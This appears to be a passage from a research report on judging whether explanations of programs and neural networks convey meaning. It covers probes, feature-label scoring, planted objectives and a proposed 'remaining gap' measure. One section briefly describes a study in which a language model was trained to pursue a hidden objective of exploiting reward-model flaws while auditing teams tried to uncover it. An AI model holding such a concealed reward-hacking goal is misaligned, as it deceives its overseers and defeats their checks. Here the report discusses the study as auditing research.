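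A linear probe was trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid action at random, the probe ranked the invented one as more suspicious 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

Yet Aghzal and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. When they adjusted the components that seemed responsible, the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Sparse dictionaries trained by other researchers yielded no interpretable features that guided these decisions. Someone using the probe could therefore predict fairly well when the model would invent an action, but would not know why it did so.

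Someone could use the routine's formula to predict every output within its working range and still not know what the code means, because the formula contains no reference to degrees or money.

### Scoring feature labels

Researchers can turn the earlier test of feature labels, in which a language model predicts a feature's activity from its label, into a score. The score is often the correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones p:

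r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Here are invented figures for two labels of one feature.

| Text | Actual | Predicted from "temperatures in Fahrenheit" | Predicted from "numbers before a degree sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bake at 350 °F | 6 | 10 | 10 |
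| a fever of 101 °F | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| a high of 25 °C | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| the train leaves at six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first label scores 0.95 and the second 0.73. Without the Celsius text, both score 0.97. The result therefore depends on whether the tester includes texts on which the two labels differ.

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most descriptions scored poorly, and just over a thousand scored 0.8 or more. Many researchers have since moved from neurons to the entries of sparse dictionaries, but this kind of score still measures only how well a description predicts activity.

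A predictor can get a perfect score without knowing what temperature is, because it only has to recognise texts that contain "°F". Someone who thought the symbol marked a currency would make the same predictions.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers who score feature labels have no independent answer key for what a feature represents. For a whole model, researchers can create a key by training an objective into it and asking other people to find that objective. This is like testing a decompiler on programs whose source code is available.

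In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind by training a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could inspect its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

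This test comes closer to testing facts about meaning, because its answer key records what the trainers wanted the model to do. But the successful teams had more to work with than the model's mechanics. They could read its answers in a language they understood, and they could search documents from its training data, which would count as provenance in the terms used for compiled programs.

Suppose researchers train a small network to calculate the warehouse's bills and give an auditor only its weights. She might work out that it computes ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 and report that it converts temperatures. The answer key says that it calculates bills, so she fails even though she described the computation correctly. She would pass if the key contained only the formula. Such a test therefore examines meaning facts only if the planted objective is a purpose rather than a pattern of behaviour.

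### Explaining without succeeding, and succeeding without explaining

The tests so far rest on the assumption that a good score on one task indicates broader understanding. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, questions this assumption for language models. He had Claude Opus 4.5 improve a system step by step. At each step, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the problem, chose an intervention and then received the result.

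In one set of experiments, it tried to speed up ten small programs with compiler settings, using only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of an image classifier and could see directly whether training was going well. An action counted as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

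| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training an image classifier | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. For the classifier, the model correctly attributed instability to a change of training method, but its remedy failed and the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

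Chacón Sartori concludes that success and a correct explanation are not enough to attribute understanding to a system, which must also act as it does because of its explanation. The examples support this warning, but the percentages are weaker evidence that success and correct explanation systematically diverge. If both scores cover the same steps, the action succeeded and the explanation was correct in at least half of the steps with the classifier. The low explanation score on the other task may also reflect poor measurement, since a correct explanation fails if the indicators don't capture its mechanism. An appendix reports an average action success rate of at most 33.3% on the compiler task with different amounts of feedback, which the paper does not reconcile with the 72%.

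The same warning applies to people. In the Quarto! experiment, the linked explanation seemed to help students choose moves but not answer factual questions, so testing only one of these abilities would have led to a different conclusion. Even using both kinds of test would not cover the facts about meaning in Chacón Sartori's experiments, because a program's speed does not depend on whether its numbers represent temperatures or prices.

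### Passing while ignorant of the meaning facts

A programmer could analyse the warehouse's billing routine perfectly but believe it is part of a thermometer. The table lists how she, or someone with a similar misconception about another program or network, would do on each kind of test.

| Test | Could she pass? |
|---|---|
| Questions about the order of statements and the flow of data | yes |
| Linking the code to real-world objects | no, unless names in the code supply the links |
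| Choosing good moves in a game | no, if she is wrong about how to win |
| Finding planted errors with a specification | yes |
| Finding planted errors without a specification | only those that look wrong on any reading, such as a crash |
| Predicting a network's outputs | yes |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its label | yes |
| Finding a planted objective | only if the answer key describes behaviour |
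| Improving a program's speed and explaining the improvement | yes |

Asking her what the routine is for would expose the mistake. But by the argument from identical copies, she and the examiner would both have to get the right answer from somewhere other than the code.

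## A measure of the gap that remains

A programmer who mistakes the billing routine for a thermometer will fail any question about its purpose. Her failure shows that she lacks something, but not how much, or how much of it an explanation could supply. The measure proposed below is meant to quantify both. Its parts come from information theory, physics teaching and research on explanations, but the combination is new to this report, and nobody has tested it on readers.

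### What an ideal observer gains from an explanation

Let M be what a program's values stand for, X the mechanical facts about the program, and E an explanation computed from X alone. The conditional entropy H(M | X) is the average uncertainty about M, in bits, that remains for an ideal observer who knows X. This observer can carry out any calculation and knows how often each meaning occurs with each set of mechanical facts.

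Such an observer could have worked out E for herself, so reading it doesn't change the probability she gives to any meaning m:

P(m | X, E) = P(m | X).

Entropy depends only on these probabilities, so

H(M | X, E) = H(M | X).

The result still holds if the explanation method makes random choices, as a language model may when it labels features, provided the choices don't depend on what this particular program's values stand for.

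Suppose the observer knows every register value in the routine, and the temperature and price readings are equally likely. Her uncertainty is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit after she reads the best possible account of the arithmetic. If 95% of such routines convert temperatures and the rest calculate bills, her uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The reduction comes from knowledge of other programs, since the registers are the same in both cases. It holds only on average. If this copy is in a billing terminal, the observer assigned the correct reading a probability of 5%, and her surprise on learning it is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely would have been surprised by only 1 bit.

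In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a similar result about decisions. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy might have the patient's data, a model's prediction, and an explanation computed from the two. An ideal decision-maker does equally well with or without the explanation, however her decisions are scored. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help must assume that people use information imperfectly. People do, but that alone doesn't make explanations useful. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

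### Why explanations can help limited observers

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has, by Shannon's definition, all the information in it, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. In practice she learns almost nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to what an observer can do with it. They represent the observer by a set V of prediction methods. Each method f takes what she knows, x, and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Her remaining uncertainty is

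H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that methods in V can reach,

and the usable information that X gives her about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that she knows nothing about the case in hand. If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's measure. For a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Decrypting the message tells an ideal observer nothing new, but it lets an ordinary reader read it.

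In a collection of deliberately scrambled programs, half compute ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32, and 95% of these convert temperatures while the rest calculate bills. The other half compute ⌊6x/5⌋ + 32, and 95% of these calculate bills while the rest handle temperatures from an unusual sensor. An engineer with an hour to spend can't tell which formula a scrambled program computes, so she can do no better than give each meaning a probability of 50%. With an explanation that states the formula, she can judge the meaning as well as the ideal observer.

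| Observer | Uncertainty with code only | With code and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with an hour | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Ideal observer | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |

The explanation gives the engineer 0.71 more bits of usable information because somebody else has done the computation for her. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this kind of quantity, the information that one source makes usable beyond what another already provides.

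The same true explanation can also mislead her. If the program computes ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 in a billing terminal, her surprise at the right answer rises from 1 bit to 4.3 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value of information for a single case can be negative, as it is here. The average can't be negative under the definition of Xu and colleagues, but only because they assume that an observer can ignore what she is given, which people can't always do with a persuasive explanation.

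Explanations can also reveal patterns that an observer with limited computing power would struggle to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn the larger objects that emerge, such as the moving patterns called gliders, and predict what they will do. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure of this kind an observer can learn, separate from what the observer still can't predict.

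Even when an explanation contains the relevant information, an observer may not extract it. Guo and colleagues tested this on two small language models, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. A judge was given an input and a list of features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to decide which kind of model it was looking at. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could have used. But when a language model stood in for a human judge, three features raised its accuracy by only two percentage points, and five raised it by four.

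### Missing computation and missing facts

The engineer's uncertainty has two parts:

H_V(M | X) = [H_V(M | X) − H(M | X)] + H(M | X).

She could remove the bracketed part, 0.71 bits in the example, with more time, better methods or a good explanation. The last term, 0.29 bits, would remain even for an ideal observer who knew only the code. Removing it requires a fact from outside the code, such as the label on the device's case. If both meanings were equally likely for each formula, the last term would be the whole bit, and no explanation computed from the code could reduce it.

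An outside fact may be useless until someone has explained the code. Suppose the engineer has the warehouse's price list, which charges 1.8 per unit plus 32. She can't match the list to scrambled code. If she learns the formula but doesn't have the list, she will probably take it for a temperature conversion. With both, she can be fairly sure that the program calculates bills. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that an explanation that reveals little about the answer can still improve decisions if it helps people make better use of what they already know, for instance by warning them that a model is unreliable. An experimenter therefore has to control what outside knowledge the readers bring, or she may credit the explanation with what they already knew.

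### The remaining gap

Most readers would find it hard to express their uncertainty in bits, but they can answer questions. An experiment could go as follows.

1. The experimenter chooses some programs and writes questions about their meaning facts, such as whether the routine's output of 69 for an input of 21 needs fixing.
2. Somebody who hasn't seen the questions produces explanations from the programs' mechanics.
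3. The experimenter assigns readers at random to three groups. One gets only the code, another gets the code and the explanation, and another also gets the specification, the makers' notes and a description of where each program runs. These documents must not state the answers word for word, or the test would measure only whether people can find a sentence.
4. She calculates the proportion of correct answers in each group: S(X), S(X+E) and S(full).

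The remaining gap is then

[S(full) − S(X+E)] / [S(full) − S(X)].

If the fully informed readers score 0.90, those with the explanation 0.66 and those with only the code 0.30, the gap is (0.90 − 0.66)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 0.40. The explanation has supplied 60% of what the code-only readers lacked, and 40% is still missing. The gap is measured from 0.90 rather than from a perfect score because people make some mistakes even with every document in front of them, and those mistakes aren't due to the explanation.

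A gap of 0 means the explanation helped as much as all the documents, and a gap of 1 means it didn't help at all. If the explanation lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.24, the gap would be 1.1. The formula also works in bits if readers state probabilities and are scored by the negative of their average surprise. The engineer's scores are then −1 with the code and −0.29 with the explanation. If the documents would make her certain of the right answer, S(full) is 0 and her remaining gap is 0.29.

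Teachers have long used a similar ratio. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake (2001) divides a class's improvement by the largest improvement it could have made. If a class averages 44% before a course and 63% afterwards, it has improved by 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalised gain is 0.34.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the same formula to language models' explanations of their own answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 18 models, the explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions. If a fully informed observer would always be right, the remaining gap was between 63% and 89%. The formula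 for meaning has the same form but needs different questions, because these are all about behaviour.

Ratios of this kind have known weaknesses. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) points out that a student with a perfect score before the course gets a normalised gain of minus infinity, whatever they score afterwards. It also cites a study in which men gained more than women only when the researchers used this measure. The remaining gap is undefined if code-only readers do as well as fully informed ones, and unstable if they do nearly as well. If the two groups score 0.85 and 0.90, a change of one percentage point in the explanation group moves the gap by 0.2. In the example with 0.30, the same change moves it by less than 0.02. Anyone reporting the ratio should also report the three scores.

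The experiment also needs a fourth group that gets a sham explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlap. Without the random highlights for comparison, one might have credited all ten points to the content of the explanation.

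### Identical programs with different meanings

Readers with a good explanation might score 0.66 because they know what such programs usually do. An experimenter can test this with pairs of identical programs that have different meanings, such as the same routine in a weather station and in a billing terminal. She shows readers the same code and explanation for both, and asks a question whose right answer differs between the two.

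Let q₁ be the probability that a reader gives the answer that is right for the weather station, and q₂ the probability that she gives the one that is right for the terminal. She has nothing to tell the copies apart, so both probabilities are the same whichever copy she is looking at. Her expected score over the pair is

(q₁ + q₂)/2.

The two answers exclude each other, so q₁ + q₂ is at most 1 and the score is at most 50%. Always answering "temperature" gets exactly half the questions right. Knowing that 95% of such routines convert temperatures doesn't help, because the experimenter has made the two meanings equally common.

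The limit applies to any explanation computed from the mechanics. If code-only readers score 0.30 and fully informed readers score 0.90, the remaining gap can't fall below (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.30), or about 0.67. Readers who reliably do better than 50% must have information from another source, perhaps a folder name that revealed the answer or an explanation writer who had seen the documentation. In a small test, a score above 50% can also be luck, since someone guessing at random on 200 such questions will get at least 57% right about 3% of the time.

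A similar control exists for systems that answer questions about pictures. The answers in an older dataset could often be guessed without looking at the images, so *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) matched each question with two similar images that have different answers. A system can get both answers right by examining the images carefully, but when programs are identical, even perfect inspection of the code can't raise the score above 50%.

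An experimenter may be able to find suitable code in real software. *Safe ICF* (Coutant, Taylor and Demetriou, 2010) found that large C++ programs contain many functions whose machine code is identical to another function's. Merging the duplicates could in theory remove as much as 10% of the code, and it removed about 6% from a selection of Google's programs. After merging, the position in the code doesn't always identify which of the merged functions is running, so Coutant and colleagues have the debugger examine the chain of calls that led there. That chain is also a mechanical fact about the larger program, and readers who could see it might do better than 50% without any outside facts. The experimenter therefore has to make the pairs match in everything the readers see.

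### Disputed answer keys

The formula requires each question to have a right answer, but philosophers disagree about what makes an answer right. For the surplus thermometer chips in the warehouse, the right answer could be "degrees", which is what the designers meant, or "money", which is how the clerks use the numbers. If the explanation leads every reader to answer "degrees", the remaining gap may be close to 0 if "degrees" is counted as right and 1 or more if "money" is.

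Even undisputed cases can have several good answers, such as temp and temperature for a decompiled variable. *In Nomine Function* (2019) notes that a sorting function could reasonably be called "Quick-sort", "quick-array-sort" or "sort". It still counts only the name in its dataset as correct, because listing every acceptable name isn't feasible.

The experimenter can avoid some of these problems by asking "What do the clerks use this number for?" instead of "What does this number mean?" She can also accept any answer that a panel of fully informed people would accept. If the panel members disagree, S(full) will be low, a sign that the key may be flawed.

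None of this helps if there is no fact of the matter, as Dennett thinks is sometimes the case. Guo and colleagues only call something a decision task if it has a definite true state, and measuring the remaining gap requires one too. The measure compares what readers know against an agreed key, but it can't be used to decide whether the designers, the clerks or a chip's history should determine that key.

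### Dependence on the observer and the questions

The same explanation would leave a schoolchild and an engineer with different remaining gaps. The measure should depend on the reader in this way, because an explanation has to make up for what a particular reader can't work out. Xu and colleagues describe the explicit assumptions about the observer in their own theory "as a feature instead of a bug", and the same defence answers the objection that the gap measures the readers and not the explanation. A gap of 0.40 is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the readers, their time and the questions, as in "0.40 for professional programmers with an hour, on these questions".

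Researchers who replace human readers with language models should be especially careful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) is, according to its subtitle, about language models that can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. A model that recognises the Fahrenheit formula may answer "temperature" from the code alone, so its score would be weak evidence of how much the explanation helps a person.

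The score can also change because the program has changed. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more consistently with its own explanations. After training, other models predicted its behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time without seeing any explanation, up from 73.0%. The explanations then had less to add, so their measured value fell, although they may have been no worse.

The choice of questions matters just as much. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Asking whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test of that explanation, because the answer depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills. A question about the routine could be a poor test for the same reason if it required knowledge of tax law.

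To partly address uncertainty about the task, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing sources of information across a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case. If one source is better under all of them, the choice of rule doesn't matter. Most explanations probably won't have such a clear advantage. The 50% limit for identical programs doesn't depend on the observer, so it would hold for the schoolchild, the engineer and the language model.

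### Passing without understanding

A high score might not show understanding, however well the experimenter chooses the questions. Block makes this point about the Turing test in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. A machine passes the test if a judge can't distinguish its typed conversation from a person's. Block imagines programmers who list everything a judge could type at the start of an hour's conversation and store a reply to each that his Aunt Bubbles might give. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. The machine would do as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles, but it only looks up replies, and Block thinks it has the intelligence of a jukebox.

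In principle, a similar table for the remaining gap could hold a correct answer to every question an examiner might ask about a program. Someone using it would score full marks even on questions she had never seen. Holding questions back still rules out such a table in practice, because there are far too many possible questions for anyone to store an answer to each. Block accepts that his machine is too big to exist. It is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, which has to cover every conceivable case, but the remaining gap is a measurement and doesn't define understanding. Block also agrees that performance is evidence of competence.

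Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain what such a test might be evidence of. In their view, someone understands a subject if her mental model of how its parts are related lets her predict and compress facts about it. By the description-length measure mentioned earlier, a model compresses a body of data if the model and whatever it leaves unpredicted take fewer bits to state than the data alone. Kepler's three laws, for example, replaced a thick book of planetary positions with a few rules and some starting values. The table of answers fails this condition because it is as long as the data it is supposed to predict.

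Queloz and Beckmann accept that someone can get perfect marks in an exam without understanding anything. They recommend looking for several signs of understanding, including success on new and difficult cases, answers to "what if" questions, a concise explanation of the principle, and errors that follow a pattern. A reader who knows that the routine serves a weather station can work out from that one fact that the input should sometimes be negative, that an output of 250 probably means a broken sensor, and that the constant 32 would have to go if the display switched to Celsius. Someone who had memorised only the first two answers would probably miss the third.

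But compression doesn't show what someone has understood. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with a stenographer who copies the same astronomical records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but the stenographer has learned about the notation, not the planets. Similarly, a programmer who reduces millions of the routine's inputs and outputs to ⌊9x/5⌋ + 32 has understood its arithmetic. To test whether she understands its meaning, an experimenter must have her compress the answers to the meaning questions. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of identical programs, and the experimenter tossed a coin to order the two copies in each pair. Recording which copy is which takes 100 bits, and no model of the code can shorten that record on average.
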